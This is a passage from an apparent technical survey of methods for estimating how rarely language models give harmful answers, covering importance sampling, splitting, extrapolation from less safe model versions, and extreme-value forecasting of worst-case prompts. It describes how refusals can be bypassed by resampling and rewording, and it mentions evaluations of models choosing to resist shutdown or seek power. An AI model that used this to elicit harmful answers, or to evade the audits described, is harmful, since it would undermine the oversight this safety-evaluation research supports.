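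An auditor could still do some calibration by fitting the correction to events common enough for naive sampling to measure, then applying it to rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu similarly tuned their own method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. But this assumes that a method's errors on common events resemble its errors on rare ones, which would be false for a sampler that returns zeros only for the rarest tokens.

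Their alternative is a family of losses that stay finite at zero, so they can score the raw estimates. For a true probability F, the loss is

F^(α−2) · ∫ |t − F| · (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where t runs over all values between the estimate and F. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, with ε negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate both cost about 3. At α = 2 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 3 the underestimate costs 100 times as much as the overestimate. An optional extra weight makes errors on the rarest events count for more.

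The balanced setting, α = 1.5, favors low estimates when a method is unsure of the true probability. Parulekar and Liu show that a method that knows the true probability always does best by reporting it. For an unsure method, the factor in front of the integral lowers the best answer by giving more weight to the possibility that the event is very rare. If the probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the estimate with the lowest expected loss at α = 1.5 is 10⁻⁷, the same as for the log score. At α = 2 the factor disappears, and the best answer is the mean of the two probabilities, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. An auditor who wants to know how many failures to expect should therefore prefer α = 2 to the balanced setting.

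### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that applies splitting to the activations QLD uses. Splitting relies on small random steps, which are hard to take in text because changing one token can greatly change the model's output. Activations are continuous, so they allow small steps. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so a score of zero means the model is about to output the target.

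The method first records activations from 65,536 random inputs and fits a probability distribution to them. It then runs splitting on 2,000 activations, using the fitted distribution in place of the original one. At each level, it keeps the top 40% and takes 900 small steps per copy. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

The table gives Parulekar and Liu's average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with no correction to the estimates. The three figures in each cell are for models with one, two and four layers, and lower is better.

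| Method | Both errors cost the same (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,020 / 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,550 |

Without the correction, the importance samplers rank last instead of first. Most of their loss probably comes from estimates of zero. At α = 1.5, the loss for an estimate of zero is about 3,400 if the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and about 30 if it is 10⁻⁹. These penalties depend on ε, so the exact size of the gap means little. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code that chooses QLD's direction, which improved its results, so Wu and Hilton's ranking may have somewhat underrated QLD in any case. The two importance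 samplers swap ranks as the models grow, as they did in the original comparison.

Whether QLD or splitting has lower losses depends on α. Splitting does better when the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although on the two-layer model the difference is too small to mean much. QLD does much better when the loss penalizes underestimates more. Its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss penalizes overestimates only lightly at α = 2. Splitting's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but some are far too low, and a few such errors dominate its average loss. At α = 2, underestimating one token's probability by a factor of 100,000 adds about 390 to the average loss over 256 tokens.

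Noise in the "true" probabilities makes the methods harder to compare. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion random inputs produce only about four hits, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by number of hits. Splitting had the lower loss at α = 1.5 in every group with fewer than 2,000 hits (probabilities below about 5 in 10 million), including groups whose reference values were fairly accurate. For more common targets, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models.

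### Choosing a method for an audit

An auditor has to decide how serious underestimates and overestimates would be before choosing an estimator. If the estimate will determine whether a potentially disastrous system is deployed, an underestimate may lead to the disaster, while an overestimate leads to delay and further tests. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. An auditor who chooses α after seeing the estimates can favour whichever method gives the more convenient answer.

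QLD's advantage at α = 2 comes from a bias that happens to be in the safe direction, not from better information about rare outputs, and the bias may not be in that direction on another model. On hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model, QLD's average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low. An auditor could instead multiply the estimate from splitting by a safety factor. But splitting's typical error varied between settings from a factor of about 5 to over 1,000, and a safety factor of 1,000 would turn an estimate of one in a billion into one in a million.

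Running both methods takes little time. On the two-layer model, QLD took 1.3 seconds per target and splitting took about 7 minutes. If their estimates disagree by several orders of magnitude, at least one is badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both methods assume some kind of independence between whitened activations.

### Errors from a fitted distribution

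Splitting on activations estimates how often the target would appear if activations followed the fitted distribution. Using more steps or more copies brings the estimate closer to that frequency, but that frequency may still be far from the true probability.

Parulekar and Liu tested different distributions on 12 difficult targets for hexadecimal strings. With a normal distribution, the estimates for 11 targets were at least 1,000 times too low. Their default, a Student-t distribution with heavier tails, reduced this to one target. Even heavier tails reduced it to zero, as did a version in which several activations could be extreme together. The choice of distribution made much less difference on two other input distributions. An auditor without the true answers would have had no obvious way to tell which tails were heavy enough. Wu tried more mechanistic estimates that assumed normally distributed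 activations. These also performed poorly on this benchmark because the real activations were far from normal.

Repeating the estimate does not reveal the error. When Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on the same target, the estimates typically agreed to within about 25%, even though their average could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in error. Checks also suggested that the random steps explored the fitted distribution well, which is further evidence that the error comes from the distribution itself.

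The method can also reach activations that no text would produce. QLD has the same problem, because a combination of two real activations may not correspond to any input.

### The distance from real audits

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The outputs that matter in an audit, such as working instructions for a weapon, are hundreds of tokens long, and many different wordings would count as failures. Real prompts are also not random strings of independent tokens, and a four-layer model is tiny. Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark, so their fitted distribution has not been tested on a modern model.

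Later work has moved to longer outputs and larger models, mostly by fixing the prompt and estimating its elicitation probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues adjust a copy of the model's weights until it produces the rare output often, then use the copy as the proposal distribution. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In the main tests, the rare event was a given token appearing anywhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

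These events also have much better reference values. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to the target token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging the sums over many answers, estimates the true probability even if the token never appears. For the rarest GPT-2 events, the standard error was 0.74%. This works because the event is a single token, and there is no equivalent for events such as "gives dangerous advice". For those events, the proposal also needs a training signal that covers all the main ways the event can happen, or it will sample some of them too rarely.

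Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to unfinished answers, which requires no proposal distribution. At intervals they group the answers by how likely each seems to end in failure, judging partly from the model's activations. They copy answers in promising groups, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, and it cannot exceed 1 because the weights always add up to 1. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise and can still leave it at zero. They tested the method on safety-related tasks with small models and modern large ones.

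Neither method estimates how often users would send a prompt that makes the model fail. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, an auditor who applies either method to 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including a prompt that causes failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a method that could cover inputs too. It measures failure rates on interpolated versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolates to the model itself. Any pass/fail test can define a failure, including whether a whole red-teaming process finds a harmful answer. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the degree of interpolation, which was observed in experiments but may not hold elsewhere.

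## Estimating how often one prompt gets a harmful answer

A language model that refuses a harmful request may answer the same request on another try, because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose its reply opens with "Sure" one time in 10,000 and with a refusal otherwise. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a reply that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to help. The elicitation probability is then about one in 10,000, and nearly every test of that prompt will end in a refusal.

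In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such prompts are. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT benchmark to five small models trained to refuse. For each request, they recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer.

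| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from about 5 to about 232. More sampling can also change which model looks safer, as Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but worse after 1,000. Some of the answers marked harmful may be judge errors, which add up over so many answers, but the same judge put only 17.9% of requests in the last column for Olmo-3-7B.

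### A less safe version of the model as the proposal

This brute-force approach took more than 3 million answers per model, and it still says little about requests with a probability below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore turned to importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a version of the same model, altered to refuse less often, and they can adjust the strength of the alteration. The importance weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token:

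weight = ∏ p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) / q(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Here p is the original model and q is the less safe version. Suppose the original helps with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, the less safe version helps half the time, and both word their helpful answers the same way. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe version would contain about 250 harmful ones and measure the original's probability to within about 5%. A sample of 500 answers from the original would most likely contain no harmful ones.

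In practice the two versions also word their answers differently, and small differences add up over a long answer. If the wording adds 0.02 per token to the divergence, it adds 6 over a 300-token answer, which by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule multiplies the required sample by about 400. Angell and colleagues have two ways of keeping the proposal closer to the original.

The first is to mix the two models at every token, so that the next token comes from

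q_mix = (1 − α) · q + α · p.

Mixing a share α of the original model's distribution into the proposal at each token guarantees that the proposal can produce any answer the original can. However, it limits the weights much less than drawing a share α of whole answers from the original, which would cap every weight at 1/α. Token-by-token mixing caps each token's factor in the weight at 1/α, so with α = 0.5 the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰.

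The second is to let the less safe version write the first few tokens and the original write the rest, so that every factor for those later tokens is exactly 1. This should work well if the opening words largely decide whether the model helps, and less well for answers that start out harmless and turn harmful later.

That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the handover point. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers under random settings, weight the harmful ones to represent the original model, and pick the combination that makes those answers most probable. They can score a new combination without generating more answers. They do this on 10% of the requests and use the chosen combination for all of them, which saves work but assumes that the model's failures are similar across requests.

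### What brute force can check

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 answers sampled from the chosen proposal mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers sampled from the original. Angell and colleagues report matching brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested flattering agreement and invented facts, two failures that ordinary users might meet, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the failure was rarest.

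The comparison is convincing for probabilities of one in 1,000 and above, where brute force finds ten or more harmful answers. At one in 10,000 it finds about one, and a single hit in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Below that, brute force usually finds none, and Angell and colleagues left out every request with a count of zero, which was about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving these out also skews the remaining brute-force figures upward, because about a tenth of requests with a true probability of one in 100,000 would get a hit by luck and enter the comparison with a figure at least ten times too high.

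The zeros could have provided a partial check on the importance sampling estimates. By the rule of three, no harmful answers in 10,000 implies a probability below about 3 in 10,000, so a much higher estimate for such a request would have revealed an error. But under-coverage makes estimates far too low, and no feasible amount of brute-force sampling could reveal that error.

### The same request in other words

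Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. In their most extreme example, Phi-4 was asked a question about demeaning someone because of their gender. Its estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original question and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the riskiest rewording, about 300 million times higher.

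The lower figure is hard to trust. Checking it directly would take about 200 billion answers to see one harmful answer. The estimate also reflects only the harmful answers that the less safe version happened to write, so the true probability could be far higher if the original's most likely harmful answers look different. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same question was exactly zero, which is very unlikely to be right for a model that samples its words. Rewording the question raised that estimate to 14%.

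The higher figures are better supported. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from the original models for each of 100 requests, first as written and then in the riskiest rewording. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wording matters a great deal, even if the factor of 300 million is an exaggeration.

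An auditor who tests only one wording of a request may therefore miss nearly all of its risk. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording. If people used the 25 rewordings equally often, the riskiest one alone would bring the average to at least 0.8%, over 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

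### Predicting the worst of a new batch of prompts

With estimates for many prompts, an auditor can predict how bad the worst prompt in a new batch will be. Let G(τ) be the share of tested prompts whose estimated probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of tested prompts have more than a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, a batch of 100 new prompts has about a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

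Angell and colleagues tested this on the 7,725 reworded prompts, using a random 30% to predict the rest, and the predictions were close at several thresholds. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The "true" values for the new prompts also came from the same estimator, so the test would not reveal an error common to both groups. The formula also gives zero probability to a prompt worse than the worst one tested, and estimating that probability requires extreme value theory.

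### Training a proposal for each failure

Building a less safe version this way requires examples of the harmful behaviour, and tuning it requires some sampled failures. Both are hard to get when the failure has a probability of one in a billion. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang, Mittal and colleagues, needs neither, because it trains a copy of the model towards the failure using a signal that is informative even when no failure occurs.

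If the copy produces the failure in a share r of its answers, the squared relative error of an estimate from N answers is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far the copy's failing answers differ from those the original would give. With r = 0.5 and no mismatch, 100 answers give 10% error. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 50, it takes about 10,000. Pushing a copy hard towards a failure tends to raise both r and χ², because training settles on the few routes to the failure that are easiest to find and neglects the rest.

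The training objective therefore combines a reward for progress towards the failure with a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the failure is a particular word appearing somewhere in the answer, the reward is the log-probability of that word averaged over the steps of the answer, which rises long before the word ever appears.

Yang and colleagues penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy from the original, in the direction that grows when the copy puts too much probability on a few answers. The copy writes those answers often, so they turn up in a batch of its answers. Penalising χ² itself, the obvious alternative, could make a large mismatch look small, because most of χ² can come from failing answers that the copy almost never writes and that a batch tends to miss. The Kullback–Leibler penalty also compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next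 token, so it can guide training before the first failure appears.

If the penalty is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few routes and the estimates come out far too low, but if it is too strong, failures stay rare. Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the weights become too uneven. They measure this unevenness by the effective sample size, calculated over the whole batch at first and over only the failing answers once 10% of answers fail.

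None of this recovers a route to failure that the reward leaves out, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so they advise choosing a reward that is too broad rather than too narrow. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, an auditor could reward the delete command alone. Every real failure includes that command, though the copy would waste samples on attempts without permission, which count as zero. In a small test with single words, the error was lowest when the reward and the failure matched exactly, and it grew as they diverged.

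Yang and colleagues tested 319 combinations of model, answer length and event. For some of the GPT-2 Small combinations, the table shows how many answers are needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Naive sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in a 50-token answer (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times |
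| Three tokens in a set order, 10-token answer | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token answer | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in a set order, 10-token answer | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | None (takes 2.4 times as long) |

In the first row, the computation takes about 37 minutes on one processor instead of nearly 25 days. The last row shows that training a copy isn't worthwhile for events as common as one in 10,000, which are about the rarest Angell and colleagues could verify. The gains also shrink as events become more complicated. When three tokens can appear in any order, the copy has to learn all six possible orders, which is harder than learning one.

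The test closest to a real safety failure used a profanity classifier, which adds up a score for each word and flags an answer if the total exceeds a threshold. At the strictest threshold, Iterative Unalignment needed 384 answers on Gemma 2, while naive sampling needed about 47,000. Harmful advice has no such formula, so an auditor would have to invent a reward for it and could not easily tell what that reward left out. Each failure also needs its own training run, which took about 45 minutes on Gemma 2 even for 10-token answers.

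### Extrapolating from less safe versions

Importance weights are what make long answers difficult, and Logit Path Extrapolation does without them. Pernice and Aranguri blend the original model with a less safe version by averaging their logits at every token:

logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe.

At α = 1, the blend is the original model. The researchers start close to α = 1 and lower α in steps of 0.05 until the blend helps with the request at least half the time. They then raise α back towards 1, measuring how often the blend helps at each step, and stop when they see no more harmful answers. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of those rates and extend it to α = 1 to estimate how often the original model would help.

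Suppose the blend gives a harmful answer 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.5. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.1, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 3 in 10 million. This method magnifies errors in the measured rates. If the second rate were really 6%, the estimate would be about 2 in 100,000, over 60 times higher. An error of that size is quite possible with 100 runs per step, because 3% is then only three harmful answers. Fitting more points reduces the error.

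Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful prompts that the model refused 100 times out of 100. They divided these into prompts it answered at least once in 100,000 runs and prompts it never answered. They then checked whether the method's estimates ranked the first group above the second. The estimates ranked them as well as naive sampling that used up to 30 times as many runs.

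Ranking prompts is easier than measuring their rates, because estimates that were all 1,000 times too low would still give a perfect ranking, even though the audit would be badly wrong. A developer can use a good ranking to decide which prompts to fix first, but needs the rates themselves to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the comparison used the less safe version directly as the proposal, without the mixing, handover and tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

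### Rewriting answers in small steps

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the original model without altering it. They cut an answer at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version so that high-scoring answers become more common. They then combine runs with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores into one estimate. They tried this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, measuring how often it produces text that is very hard to read. By their own checks, the estimates for the rarest texts are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

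In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reused the next-token probabilities that sampling already produces, which reduced the variance of this estimator by a median of 12%. That lowers the typical error by only about 6%.

The larger problem is that the method may not find any failures. Yang and colleagues tested it on five of their single-word events, with somewhat more computing time than their own method. It did well on the event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and reasonably well on the one at 1 in 100,000. It found no hits for the three rarer events, even though the chains could still pass the usual convergence check. They did not tune the method for each event, so a more careful run might do better.

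### What each method assumes

| Method | Access it needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | The less safe version fails in the same ways as the original |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | The reward covers every main route to the failure |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of both models at every token | The trend stays straight all the way to the original |
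| Dorman and colleagues | Answers only | Rewriting the ends of answers can reach the failures |

An outside auditor usually has no access to a leading model's weights, which rules out most of these methods unless the developer cooperates. Dorman and colleagues point out that their method would work through an ordinary paid interface, although the interface would have to let the auditor continue a half-written answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied splitting to two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). But they varied the prompt and removed the randomness from the answer, and the failure they measured in those models was excessive length. Their estimates therefore apply to an artificial distribution of prompts and don't give the chance that one prompt gets a harmful answer.

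The assumption about the less safe version seems the most fragile. Suppose the original model's rare harmful answers are mostly written as fiction, while the less safe version answers the question directly. The fictional answers would seldom appear in the sample, and the estimate would be too low with a small error bar, as happened with the stand-in drivers in crash testing. The splitting method of Liu, Didier and colleagues avoids this problem because every token comes from the original model. It also lets an auditor change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may produce too few of the answers that count as failures under the new one.

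All of these tests used short, single answers. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. They give a formula for conversations, which also needs a simulated user, but they did not test it. An AI agent can write 100,000 tokens in one task. If the proposal's divergence is only 0.001 per token, the total is 100, and the required sample is around 10⁴³ runs. Keeping the sample near 1,000 runs would require a divergence of 0.00007 per token, which leaves very little room to make failures more common. Text the agent only reads, such as tool output, adds no factors of its own.

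Handing over to the original model would help if the auditor knew where failures begin, because only the altered steps would contribute to the weight. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they made traffic hostile only at dangerous moments. For a harmful request, the natural place to alter the model is the start of the answer, but an agent's fatal mistake could come at step 3 or step 300. Logit Path Extrapolation has no weights that could become extremely large, but nobody has shown that its straight-line extrapolation holds over long runs. Splitting would require copying the agent's environment along with its unfinished work. That is feasible in a sandbox, but not after the agent has sent an email or moved money.

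## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from small tests

An auditor who can test 1,000 prompts on a model that will receive millions needs to know about prompts worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, proposed extrapolating from the test results. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, estimates how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and extends that trend to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

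The method can give a warning before anything has gone wrong. If two models each refuse all 1,000 attempts to get a harmful answer, both have a failure count of zero. But one may be much closer to failing, because the most effective prompt might have a one in 1,000 chance of success on that model and a one in a billion chance on the other.

### A straight line in the tail

Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert it to an elicitation score:

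ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score ψ rises with p and can take any real value, so any value the auditor extrapolates converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is

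1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β) when x is large.

The constants μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. The logarithm of this chance falls in a straight line as x increases. Individual scores inherit the pattern, because the chance that the maximum exceeds a very high level is roughly the sample size times the chance that a single score does. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

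ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

Q(n) ≈ −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the top score by a fixed amount, which is equivalent to dividing −ln p by a fixed factor.

Suppose the top one in 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it reaches 3.89 for the top one in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. A deployment of 100,000 prompts should therefore include one that works about one time in 50, even though the best of the 1,000 test prompts worked one time in 1,000.

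Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test prompts, those scores range from about the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000, as in the example.

The theorem does not guarantee a straight line. The maximum of a sample from a normal distribution also tends towards the Gumbel type, but ln S for a normal distribution bends steadily downwards. The curve looks straight over a short stretch of the tail, and the error grows as the auditor extends the line. Jones and colleagues also justify their choice of the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the main evidence for the line has to come from experiments.

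### Three ways to express the risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts in a deployment. Its forecast is the probability that corresponds to Q(n), which is 2% in the example.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the auditor uses the line to find the n at which the top prompt reaches the threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 7 million would get a harmful answer at least 10% of the time.

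Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The risk of at least one harmful answer across a deployment can be high even when every individual prompt looks safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, this aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

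For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, designed to draw out the answer. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest test scores. They compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores.

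They also tested for misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist shutdown or whether to take an option that brings more power. Here the 100,000 prompts were system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
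|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For misuse, the worst-query forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was surprisingly large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the other 28% of forecasts were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline barely improved. The line gave underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

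The very small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because a model choosing between two options often gives the worse one a substantial probability, which leaves little room for error on this scale. Where no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned option, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

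### What counts as a harmful answer

Most of the misuse results use a proxy for the elicitation probability, because sampling enough answers to every prompt would take a lot of compute. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the proxy is the probability that the model gives one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model but misses every other wording. If a model always helps but gives each word of a 15-word sentence only a 50% chance, the probability of that exact sentence is about 3 in 100,000, so the proxy would make the model look fairly safe even though it is fully compliant.

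For behaviour frequency, the proxy is the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher and takes just as little compute to calculate, but using it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

The most realistic test sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability seen in testing. When a prompt with a success rate above 50% appeared only in the deployment set, the forecast had predicted such a prompt 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that their per-prompt estimates,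 which need less compute, could replace the fixed sentence.

### Forecasts for a red team

A red team with a fixed budget could use the forecasts to decide which model should write its attacks. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Based on a small sample of each model's prompts, the forecasts were right about which model was the better use of the budget in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the actual difference between the two options was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

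Jones and colleagues see forecasting as a complement to adversarial search. Adversarial search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and miss others that do occur. Forecasting depends on different assumptions, about how test results generalise, so they suggest using both.

### When the line is wrong

A line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. In the worked example, if the top prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 2% to 0.6%, and if it were 2 × 10⁻³, the forecast would rise to 6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. About one in ten sets of 1,000 test prompts will include a one-in-10,000 prompt, which the fit will treat as a one-in-1,000 prompt.

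*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this noise usually makes the line too steep, so forecasts tend to be too high. That would help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A different rule for assigning a rarity to each score can remove the bias, but not the noise.

Failures of a kind missing from the test set are more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about five. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so the forecast would still be 2%, as if the trick didn't exist. Fitting a different curve to the same scores would not help.

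Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tried, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size. This was a hard test because it used only 44 test prompts. On a similar set of prompts, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so an auditor can't correct the error by always adjusting in the same direction.

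The forecast becomes less certain the further the line is extended. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. They expect the method to work at that scale, though nobody can afford to generate a billion prompts to check. They also suggest refitting the line during deployment as real prompts arrive, which would shorten each extrapolation and account for changes in how people use the model.

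### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to importance sampling and splitting because the latter two deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous. Since no forecaster can recover information that the test scores lack, they propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

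The main language-model experiment is a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 contains an optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually includes none, while a deployment of 891 usually includes some. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

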